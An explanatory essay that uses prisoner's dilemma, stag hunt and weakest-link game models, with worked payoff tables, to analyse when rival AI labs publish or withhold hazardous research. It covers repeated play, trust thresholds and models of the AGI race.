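# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and weakest-link models of withholding hazardous AI research

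## The choice to publish or withhold, and how a game describes it

Artificial intelligence researchers have traditionally published their findings, often with the code or the trained model, so that others can check the work and build on it. Some of these findings would also help people do serious harm, and a group that has one must decide whether to publish or withhold it. The decision gets harder when several groups can reach the same finding, because withholding it achieves little if another group publishes.

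Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Three of its models suit the choice to publish or withhold hazardous AI research. In the prisoner's dilemma, each group does better by publishing, whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, a group does better by withholding only if the others withhold too. In the weakest-link model, the most open group determines whether the finding stays secret. Which model fits matters in practice because reassurance about a rival's intentions can be enough to persuade a group to withhold in a stag hunt, but has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once.

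Suppose two labs, A and B, have each worked out the same cheap way to train an ordinary language model to break into computer networks. A lab here is any organisation able to produce such a result, whether a company, a university group or a state body. Publishing the method would bring either lab credit, recruits and perhaps customers, but it would also reach criminals who could never have worked it out themselves. The method is therefore a hazardous result, meaning a method, model, set of weights or finding whose publication would help people do serious harm. A lab shows restraint if it keeps such a result, or the harmful part of it, from the public. Each lab must decide whether to publish without knowing what the other will do.

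### What a lab can keep back

Most labs can publish part of their work and withhold the rest. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list what a researcher can release, each of which helps different people: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools. In their account, publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, and a paper without code or tools gives the least skilled attackers little they can use, at least until somebody else builds on it.

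Labs have made different choices about what to publish and what to withhold. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it described the work but at first withheld the weights of the larger versions, the learned numbers needed to run the model, because it feared mass-produced fake reviews and fake news. More recently, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reported measurements of how well manipulation of AI search tools works, but its authors withheld the templates and tooling that would let a reader carry it out. They reasoned that manipulators can already buy this know-how, while defenders lack the measurements.

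People who find a security flaw in software usually tell the maker first and the public later. Partnership on AI, which brings companies and researchers together to work out shared practices, points out that this practice transfers badly to much of AI. For example, no one is responsible for fixing people's inability to spot realistic fake video, so it is unclear whom the discoverer of a way to make it should warn. The same guidance notes that in some cases even the news that a capability exists could be dangerous. It also describes ways to withhold research temporarily, such as waiting until another group is close to publishing similar work, a policy that makes a lab's restraint depend on its rivals.

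Labs also withhold results for commercial reasons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that when AI researchers at the time withheld results, they usually did so because of intellectual property. Partnership on AI warns of a company whose restrictive release policy "claims to be motivated by responsible publication" but actually protects trade secrets. Under either motive, outsiders see a paper with the crucial part missing, so missing details are weak evidence that a lab is holding back for safety.

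### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are lab A and lab B. A strategy is a player's plan of action, and in the simplest version each lab has two strategies, publish or withhold. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. It covers everything the player cares about, so if a lab's staff would be horrified to see a hospital network go down, the lab's payoff reflects that horror as well as its revenue.

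In some games, a player has a dominant strategy, one that is better for that player whatever the others do, so there is no need to guess their intentions. Other games have no dominant strategy. When choosing a side of the road, for example, a driver does best to keep to whichever side everyone else uses. Such games can still have an equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same test. Driving has two equilibria, everyone on the left and everyone on the right. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

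### The two-lab model

Three quantities describe the case of A and B. The first is h, the harm that each lab suffers, or counts as its own loss, once the method is public. The other two are private gains from publishing. A lab gains v1 if it alone publishes, and each lab gains v2 if both publish. If one or both labs publish, the method becomes public and each lab loses h. If both withhold, nothing changes and each gets 0. In each cell below, lab A's payoff comes first.

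| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −h, v1 − h |
| **A publishes** | v1 − h, −h | v2 − h, v2 − h |

Game theorists use standard letters for the four payoffs. R, the reward, is what each lab gets when both withhold, so R = 0. T, the temptation, is what a lab gets when only it publishes, so T = v1 − h. S, the "sucker's payoff", is what a lab gets when only it withholds, so S = −h. P, the punishment, is what each lab gets when both publish, so P = v2 − h.

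The symbol h stands for the part of the harm that a lab counts in its own decision, not the total harm to the world. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) writes a private lab's objective as its profit minus a fraction of the total harm, where the fraction is the share the lab "internalizes" through liability, reputation or conscience. In those terms, h is the fraction times the total. A method that costs the public billions may have a small h if no court can trace the damage back to the paper. Two labs with the same method may also differ in h, or in what they stand to gain, although the table gives both the same values for simplicity.

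If lab B withholds, lab A gets 0 by withholding and v1 − h by publishing, so publishing is better for A only if v1 is greater than h. If B publishes, A gets −h by withholding and v2 − h by publishing. A bears the harm h either way, so publishing is better for A whenever v2 is above zero, however dangerous the method is.

Researchers often use the second comparison when they argue that "someone else will publish it anyway". Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the table, that question compares R, where everybody stays silent, with P, where everybody publishes, instead of comparing S with P. It is a good question for someone writing a rule for all labs, but a single lab does not choose for the field. If its rival has already published, the "someone else" argument is correct about that lab's own choice.

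Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of the same shape for companies deciding how responsibly to develop AI, and their list of its shortcomings also applies to decisions about publishing. Cooperation comes in degrees, and companies may fail to cooperate through lack of foresight rather than by choice, or may misread what the others are doing. Labs also interact repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier than in the single round the table describes. Here, a lab that publishes a harmless summary but keeps the training recipe secret counts as withholding, provided the summary is in fact harmless.

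### How a lab ranks outcomes, and how acts combine

Whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how each player ranks the four outcomes. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses two payoff differences to describe this ranking. "Greed" is T minus R, the gain from defecting when the other player cooperates. "Fear" is P minus S, the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other player defects. In the two-lab model, greed is v1 − h and fear is v2. Suppose that both labs would rather both withhold than both publish, so that h exceeds v2, and that v2 is above zero. Fear is then always present. If v1 exceeds h, greed is present too, publishing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If h exceeds v1, there is no greed, each lab wants to match what the other does, and the game is a stag hunt.

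Only the order of the payoffs matters for this classification. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which has payoff tables for two powers deciding whether to race towards human-level AI, warns against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their ordering. The sizes start to matter when a lab is unsure what its rival will do and has to weigh one risk against another. But a single change in the order can change the game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development, and the payoffs for one round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Unsafe play is dominant, just as publishing is in a prisoner's dilemma, but two unsafe players get 2 each while two safe players get 1 each. Game theorists call this a deadlock. The dilemma returns only over the whole race, because unsafe players run a growing risk of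 losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, which is less than 59 once the risk passes about 13 per cent.

What a conflict is about does not determine which game describes it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Publishing a dangerous method could fit either category. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows this with a single model of a race to superintelligence, in which the probability that the winner loses control of what it builds can vary. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when that probability is below 10 per cent and a stag hunt when it is above.

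The weakest-link model instead describes how separate acts combine into one outcome. Economists who study shared goods distinguish several rules for this. With carbon emissions, the total matters, so one country's cut helps whatever the others do. If each household on an island maintains its own stretch of a dyke, however, the island is only as well protected as the lowest stretch. Secrecy follows the same rule as the dyke. If a lab that withholds a method is assigned 1 and a lab that publishes it is assigned 0, the method stays secret only if the smaller of the two labs' numbers is 1, which means both must withhold.

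The table already assumes this rule, which is why −h appears in three of its four cells. The entries would be different if, for example, A and B held separate halves of a dangerous dataset and each half did half the damage once public. If B had published, A would then add h/2 of new harm by publishing too, and its gain would fall from v2 to v2 − h/2. That would make "someone else will publish it anyway" a much weaker justification.

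The combining rule helps determine the payoffs, and how the players rank those payoffs determines which game they are playing. A weakest-link problem can therefore be a stag hunt, as it is for A and B whenever h > v1 and v2 > 0, or a prisoner's dilemma.

### From building AI to publishing about it

Most formal work on competition between AI developers concerns how they build or deploy systems. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) note in *Why Open Source?* that players in earlier models of the AI race mostly choose between safe and unsafe conduct. Their model is, to their knowledge, the first in which players choose between open and closed. Each team's payoff is its scientific progress relative to its best competitor, with no term for harm. Commey's model includes harm, but only one lab in it chooses a release policy. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe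 a game between a lab, an attacker and a defender, in which the lab decides when to release an AI model useful for both attack and defence.

Results about racing don't carry over directly to publishing, partly because a lab in a race often has good reason to keep its work secret. In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, openness brings a team help from the wider community but also hands its work to competitors, so a team gains from openness only if the help outweighs the boost to its strongest competitor. Teams far behind the leaders are the most likely to gain. For a leading lab, v1 could well be negative, in which case the lab has no temptation to publish.

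Publication is also harder to reverse than a change in development speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. The risk of disaster follows a weakest-link rule, because it depends on how far the more advanced firm has got ahead of safety research. Of the two patterns they compare, racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, both are when it is moderate, and only restraint is when it is high. This is partly because a firm that pauses can count on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. In the two-lab table, by contrast, joint publication remains an equilibrium however large h becomes, as long as v2 is above zero, because a lab that withholds a method after its rival has published it cannot make it secret again.

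## The prisoner's dilemma: when publishing pays whatever others do

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, who devised it in 1950. Labs A and B can be in the same position when they decide whether to publish their attack method.

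### A worked example

Suppose publishing the method is worth 8 to a lab that publishes alone (v1 = 8) and 4 to each lab if both publish (v2 = 4), and each lab loses 5 once the method is public (h = 5). Then R = 0, T = 8 − 5 = 3, S = −5 and P = 4 − 5 = −1. Lab A's payoff again comes first in each cell.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **A publishes** | 3, −5 | −1, −1 |

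If B withholds, A gets 3 by publishing and 0 by withholding. If B publishes, A gets −1 by publishing and −5 by withholding. A therefore does better by publishing in both cases. B reasons in the same way, so both publish and each gets −1, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld. Neither lab would change its choice on learning what the other did. Promises don't help, because a lab that believes its rival's promise to withhold can still gain 3 by publishing.

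The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when v1 > h > v2 > 0. With gains of 8 and 4, h must be between 4 and 8. When h is below 4, the labs do better if both publish than if both withhold. When h is above 8, neither lab would publish alone, and the game is a stag hunt.

The width of that band is v1 − v2, the extra value of being the only publisher. If a paper is worth the same to a lab whether or not its rival also publishes, the width is zero and no level of harm produces a prisoner's dilemma.

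### The private gain from publishing

For academic researchers, the main reward for publishing is credit, which goes entirely to whoever publishes a discovery first. Sociologists call this the priority rule. If two equally fast labs finish at about the same time, each has an even chance of getting the credit, so v2 is half of v1, as in the example.

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017) that the priority rule gives competing research programmes a strong reason not to share information before a discovery, but encourages them to publish as soon as possible afterwards. His dilemma, which concerns the period before discovery, is the reverse of the labs' dilemma because secrecy is the selfish choice and all the scientists would gain from a social contract to share. A scientist with a finished hazardous result is already in the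 later period and wants to publish quickly. Strevens holds that publishing quickly then also serves society, which is true of most discoveries but not of hazardous ones.

Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replies that scientists often have a selfish reason to share before the final discovery as well. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the norm, recognised by over 90 per cent of scientists, that findings belong to the whole scientific community.) In Heesen's model, several scientists race through a multi-stage project. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next stage. Heesen proves that if later stages never earn more credit per expected month of work than earlier ones, the only equilibrium is for scientists to publish each stage as soon as they complete it.

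Two of his examples show how much that condition matters. In both, two scientists compete on a project with two stages, each worth 16 units of credit. In the first example, the stages are equally hard and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. When the rival publishes, the slower scientist expects 8 units from publishing the first stage and 5.75 from hiding it, while the faster one expects 24 from publishing and 23.25 from hiding, so both publish. In the second example, the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first. If both publish the first stage, each expects 16 units. If only one hides it, that scientist expects 17 and the rival expects 15, so both hide it.

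AI companies may be closer to the second example. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, a forum post that applies both models to artificial general intelligence (AGI), argues that whoever completes the last step towards AGI would probably take a disproportionate share of the value. If so, a company has reason to keep earlier steps secret, including dangerous ones. *To be scientific is to be communist* argues that commercial research differs from academic research, so models of academic credit may not describe a company's motives well. The assumption that publishing is in the researchers' own interest is therefore most reliable for a university group with a finished result, and least reliable for a company that sees the result as a step towards something more valuable.

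Credit can also create a dilemma over when to publish. Leiden Madtrics' *Academic publishing* compares the pressure on researchers to publish more, often at the expense of quality, to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two teams can each publish early, with incomplete work, or late, with complete and checked work. A team's best outcome is to publish early while its rival waits. The second best is for both to wait, the third is for both to publish early, and the worst is to wait while the rival publishes early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both teams publish early. If the work describes a hazardous method of exploiting software flaws, waiting might give the software's makers time to repair them. Two teams can thus face a dilemma even if both intend to publish eventually.

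A researcher can sometimes establish priority without disclosing anything. Heesen recounts that Galileo announced an observation of Saturn as an anagram in 1610, which established that he had been first without helping his rivals. In the following century, scientists could deposit a description of their work in a sealed envelope, to be opened if someone disputed who had been first. If such a deposit secured half the credit for the attack method, publishing it alone would add only 4 to what a lab already had, which is less than the harm of 5, so the temptation would be gone. But a sealed envelope would not attract customers, or recruits who choose an employer by its published work.

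### The lab's share of the harm

In the example, the gain of 8 outweighs the harm of 5 partly because each lab counts only its own share of the harm. If the method does damage worth 500 in total and each lab counts 1 per cent of it as its own loss, that loss is 5. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, starts from a similar imbalance, that those who deploy a new technology often get private benefits while the risks fall on many people. One of its examples is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when share-trading algorithms set off a wave of selling that briefly destroyed more than a trillion dollars of wealth.

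When more of the harm falls on outsiders, labs are more tempted to publish but have less reason of their own to regret it. With total damage of 500, labs A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each counts between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent of the damage as its own. If they count less than 0.8 per cent, h is below 4, and both labs are content to publish while the public loses 500. They would then have no reason to make a pact to withhold, and only outsiders such as courts, legislators or customers could change their choice. If new liability rules raised each lab's share to 2 per cent, h would be 10 and neither lab would want to publish alone.

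The lab's share also depends on the kind of harm. A tool for fraud will rarely harm the people who published it, whereas a recipe for a pandemic virus would endanger a lab's own staff and their families. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that most heads of leading Western AI labs have publicly called an AI takeover a real concern, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put its probability at 10 per cent or more. They were talking about building powerful AI, not publishing papers, but people who hold such views would presumably assign a large h to a result that could contribute to a catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma therefore fits results that do moderate damage to the labs better than the very worst ones.

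### Harmony and deadlock

The table below keeps h at 5 and changes only the gains from publishing.

| v1 | v2 | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −5 | −6 | Harmony |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −5 | 1 | Deadlock |

Harmony arises when a lab loses more than it gains by publishing, even before it counts any harm. Publishing might reveal a trade secret, for example, or expose the lab to lawsuits. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −6 by publishing. If B publishes, A gets −5 by withholding and −6 by publishing. Withholding is dominant, so the labs need no agreement to withhold. An observer might mistake this self-interest for responsible cooperation.

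In deadlock, publishing is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both labs prefer mutual publication to mutual withholding. Each lab gets 1 when both publish and 0 when both withhold. An enforceable pact to withhold would therefore make both labs worse off, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would make them better off.

Advocates of open research think that most cases are like this. Heesen states their core argument, that scientific work has the most social value when scientists share it widely, because others can build on it instead of repeating it. In the two-lab model, each lab then also gains from reading its rival's paper. If this gain is k, both S and P rise by k, since a lab can read the paper whether or not it publishes its own. Publishing remains dominant, and in the original example any k above 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock. Publication may also reduce the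 harm by helping defenders fix weaknesses that attackers would have found anyway. If that brings h below 4, the game is again a deadlock.

This is a strong case for openness in general. Something is lost every time a lab withholds a useful paper, and most papers help nobody do serious harm. The case is weaker for a result that a lab has singled out as dangerous, because the average benefit of publishing is a poor guide to an exceptional case. Deadlock also describes only what the labs prefer, and they may prefer to publish because other people will suffer the damage.

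### The RAND models of racing

In the model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries race to build AGI, and exactly one will succeed. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk reduction. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

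A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c and a stag hunt if c is larger. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. With c = 10, the payoffs are T = 74, R = 60, P = 50 and S = 26, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 30, T falls to 54, which is less than R, so neither country gains by breaking joint restraint.

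*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China, starting with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition more intense. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds a growing risk of catastrophe for everyone. Both RAND papers thus find that cooperation becomes possible when the shared danger is large enough, as it does in the two-lab model once h exceeds v1.

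Abraham and colleagues assume that a single actor's racing is enough to inflict the full harm on both. They list this as a limitation of their model, because two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. The assumption is more realistic for publishing than for racing, because secrecy follows the weakest-link rule.

Their assumption of a fixed prize does not carry over to publishing. In a race, anything that improves one country's chance of winning reduces the other's, so if both accelerate, the gains cancel and only the cost c remains. Both countries therefore prefer joint restraint to joint acceleration however small c is, and deadlock cannot arise. Two labs that both publish, by contrast, can both gain credit and learn from each other's work. The debate about open research is largely about whether labs and the public are better off when everyone publishes, and the racing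 model assumes an answer to that question.

Publishing also doesn't necessarily help a lab win the way acceleration helps a country, because it can help rivals catch up. In that case, the more cautious player's chance of winning, x in the RAND model's notation, would be above one half. If winning is worth more than losing, holding back would then be the dominant strategy and the game would be harmony.

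### Repeated play

Labs that expect to keep producing hazardous results face the choice more than once, so each can make its future restraint depend on what the other does now. The simplest such policy is the "grim trigger", in which a lab withholds every hazardous result until its rival publishes one, and from then on publishes all of its own.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a lab gives to the next round relative to the present one. δ is low if the lab is impatient or doubts there will be a next round. Suppose each round has the payoffs of the original example and lab B follows the grim trigger. If A publishes now, it gains 3 in this round but gets −1 instead of 0 in every later round. Discounted to the present, those losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good for A as publishing if this sum is at least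 3, which requires δ to be at least 0.75.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the lowest sufficient δ is (T − R)/(T − P). In the two-lab model, this is (v1 − h)/(v1 − v2). If a lab cares about the future as much as the present, δ is the probability of another round. A δ of 0.75 then means the labs expect four rounds on average, including the current one.

Restraint can last only if the labs don't know which round will be the last. If they did, both would publish in that round, since there would be no future restraint to lose. They would then have nothing to lose by publishing in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues address a related problem in a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Countries can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely enough to arrive in any one round and if, until it does, they earn more when both are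 cautious than when both accelerate. As arrival becomes more likely, restraint is harder to sustain because the final prize counts for more. In the same way, labs that expect one of them to win decisively within a year or two have few future rounds in which to benefit from restraint.

Even patient labs may fail to cooperate, because publishing in every round remains an equilibrium however high δ is. Economists have studied how people behave in repeated games by having them play for money, with a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Most participants played many games, each against one partner. When the chance of continuing was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, 51 per cent cooperated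 in the first round of their first game and 49 per cent in the first round of their seventh. When the chance was too low, experience reduced the share from 34 to 14 per cent. An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same decline.

A stricter condition also takes account of S, what a player gets by cooperating with someone who defects. It requires cooperating to be the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to defect in every round. For labs A and B, this means a δ of at least 0.875, or eight expected rounds. In the seventh game, 56 per cent of participants began by cooperating when the condition held, compared with 16 per cent when it did not. Cooperation still varied widely among the games that met the condition. It may also be harder for labs A and B to cooperate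 than for players in any of the games that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, because the labs' temptation to defect is larger relative to the benefit of cooperating.

People also differ in how willing they are to risk cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that participants who made the risky cooperative choice in a stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games. If lab leaders differ in the same way, two pairs of labs with identical payoffs might behave differently.

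Unlike labs, participants in most of these experiments learned after each round exactly what their partner had done. A lab can easily see that a rival has published, so defection is easier to detect than in a secret weapons programme. Restraint is much harder to see, because a silent rival may be withholding a dangerous result or may have none. A lab may therefore wait years without learning whether its rival is cooperating.

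### Sharing in return for restraint

A leading lab can also offer its rival something in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager model a technology race in which a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Their precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager think the civilian help contributed to this restraint, along with factors such as military alliances.

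They explain why sharing knowledge can work where money fails. If the leader makes regular payments, it will stop once the laggard is too far behind to compete. The laggard foresees this and rejects the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly.

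To add the same idea to the example, suppose that lab A leads and gives B harmless research worth 1 to B in every round in which B withholds its hazardous result. B's payoff from joint restraint rises from 0 to 1, and the lowest δ at which B will cooperate falls from 0.75 to (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. But if sharing lowers A's payoff by 0.2 per round through lost advantage, A's minimum δ rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Such a deal helps most when the leader is the more patient of the two and has knowledge that is worth much more to its rival than the leader loses by sharing it.

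Safety research may suit such an exchange. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that AGI developers could agree to share all safety-relevant information, since each would expect sharing to have little effect on who wins the race. The post concedes that some safety findings also make AI systems more capable, which would tempt a developer to break the agreement.

### Why publication resists the remedy

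Repeated play discourages defection because the other player can punish it in later rounds. Labs can punish each other this way over a series of separate results, but the threat does little to protect any one result. Suppose that labs A and B both know one dangerous method and can publish it in any month. If A publishes, it gets 3. B can respond by publishing the same method, which may take away some of A's credit if B is quick enough, but under the priority rule even a few days' delay may be too long. B then has no further way to punish A, so A's choice doesn't depend on how much it values future payoffs. A later truce could not make the method secret again.

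A pact that covers many results is also most likely to fail over the most dangerous one. Suppose labs A and B have withheld a series of results like the one in the example, and then discover one with ten times the stakes, so that v1 = 80 and h = 50. A lab that publishes it alone gains 30 at once. If only ordinary results follow, that lab loses just 1 per round from the end of cooperation, as before. The threat of ending cooperation now deters publication only if δ is at least 30/31, or about 0.97. Two labs with a δ of 0.9, which had cooperated reliably until then, would be below that threshold.

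A lab that follows the grim trigger punishes its rival by publishing further hazardous results, and each release harms the public. The lab may hesitate to do this, which makes its threat less believable. In many repeated games, strategies that forgive a single defection let players recover from an accident or a misunderstanding. Such a strategy could restore cooperation between two labs, but a method that one of them had published by mistake would still be public.

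A lab could retaliate without publishing anything, by ending joint projects or no longer sharing harmless research with the lab that broke the pact. The deal between leader and laggard allows this kind of retaliation, since the leader can stop sharing without releasing anything dangerous. The threat works only if the laggard would lose more from the end of the deal than it would gain from a single publication, and if the leader makes that clear before the laggard publishes.

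## The stag hunt: when restraint pays only if others join

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but it escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare. Each hunter does best to stay if he trusts the others to stay, and to take the hare if he doubts them. Labs A and B can face the same choice over their attack method.

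### A worked example

Suppose publishing the attack method is worth 3 to a lab whether or not its rival publishes (v1 = v2 = 3), and each lab again loses 5 once the method is public. Then R = 0, T = 3 − 5 = −2, S = −5 and P = 3 − 5 = −2.

| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **A publishes** | −2, −5 | −2, −2 |

If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −2 by publishing. If B publishes, A gets −5 by withholding and −2 by publishing. Each lab therefore does best to match the other. The game has two equilibria, one where both labs withhold and get 0 each and one where both publish and get −2 each.

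Lab A's choice thus depends on p, the probability it assigns to B withholding. Publishing gives A −2 for certain. Withholding gives it 0 with probability p and −5 with probability 1 − p, which averages −5(1 − p). Withholding is better when 5(1 − p) is less than 2, so p must be above 0.6, which is A's trust threshold.

For any stag hunt, the threshold is (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)]. In the two-lab model, this equals v2/(v2 + h − v1), which is the gain from publishing divided by the harm when v1 and v2 are equal. With a gain of 3, A would need 10 per cent confidence that B will withhold if the harm were 30, and 75 per cent if it were 4.

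The worse equilibrium can still be the safer choice. If A has no idea what B will do and sets p at one half, withholding gives A −2.5 on average and publishing gives it −2. In a symmetric game like this one, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk-dominant if its choice does better against a rival who is equally likely to publish or withhold. Joint publication is risk-dominant here, although both labs prefer joint restraint. Restraint would be both the better outcome and the safer choice only if h were above 6.

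A lab may also publish because it doubts that the other lab trusts it to withhold. Suppose A is sure that B would like both labs to withhold, but suspects that B sees only a 55 per cent chance that A will. If A is right, B will publish, so A should publish too. Both labs then publish even though both would rather withhold together and neither has misjudged what the other wants.

### Five ways to make restraint easier

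Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies deciding how responsibly to develop AI. In their table, a company gets a if both cooperate, b if it alone cooperates, c if it alone defects and d if both defect. These are R, S, T and P. A company that gives its rival a probability p of cooperating should cooperate when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

With the numbers above, this gives the 60 per cent threshold again. Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the inequality. One, high trust, is a higher p. The other four each change one payoff, and the table below shows how the threshold moves when that payoff changes by 2 in favour of restraint.

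| Factor | Change | Example for labs A and B | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | R rises to 2 | A funder rewards the labs if both withhold | 43% |
| Low exposure | S rises to −3 | A journal credits a lab that withheld the method first | 33% |
| Low advantage | T falls to −4 | Customers shun a lab that publishes alone | 43% |
| Shared downside | P falls to −4 | A second release makes the damage worse for both | 33% |

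Raising S or lowering P does more than an equal change to R or T, because it reduces what a lab loses by trusting a rival that then publishes. If that loss disappears, withholding becomes dominant and no longer requires trust. Raising R or lowering T can bring the threshold close to zero but never to zero.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. Askell and colleagues point out that when one company shows more trust in another, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that a visible loss of trust can start the opposite cycle. They expect the problem to be worse between close competitors and when a less cautious company underrates the danger. The cautious company then fears being left behind, even if its own view of the risk has not changed.

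They also hold that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves the dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, while some changes solve only the stag hunt. Extra trust, for example, can solve a stag hunt but changes nothing in a one-round dilemma. Suppose a penalty on lone publishers lowers T by 4 in both games, from 3 to −1 in the earlier dilemma and from −2 to −6 in the present stag hunt. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of 80 per cent, while the threshold in the present stag hunt falls from 60 to 33 per cent.

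However, a stag hunt can be the harder problem when a lab has a lot to lose from misplaced trust. In a stag hunt with gains of 30 and a harm of 31, the same penalty leaves the threshold at 86 per cent. A lab that is 83 per cent sure its rival will withhold would therefore withhold in the amended dilemma but publish in the amended stag hunt.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues also note. Suppose labs A and B play the earlier dilemma repeatedly with δ = 0.9, and each either follows the grim trigger or always publishes. Over the whole sequence, two labs that follow the grim trigger get 0 each, two that always publish get −10 each, and in a mixed pair the publisher gets −6 and the other lab −14. These payoffs make the repeated game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 40 per cent.

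### The dispute over the race to superintelligence

The most developed argument about which of the two games AI developers are playing concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model behind *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two sides decide whether to build it. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains W, and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner loses control with probability q, and the catastrophe that follows costs each side D. If neither builds, both get 0. The payoffs are then:

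- R = 0
- T = (1 − q)W − qD
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD
- P = −qD

P is always greater than S unless disaster is certain, so a side that expects its rival to build should build too. The type of game depends on whether T is greater than R. Building alone stops being attractive when qD exceeds (1 − q)W, which happens when q is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is the 10 per cent mentioned earlier if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

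The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that a country with nuclear weapons can hold fire and retaliate later, whereas a country that has not built superintelligence has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that mutual restraint could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". According to the post, the threshold is 50 per cent only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. It adds that the pain of losing the race cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it affects neither T nor R.

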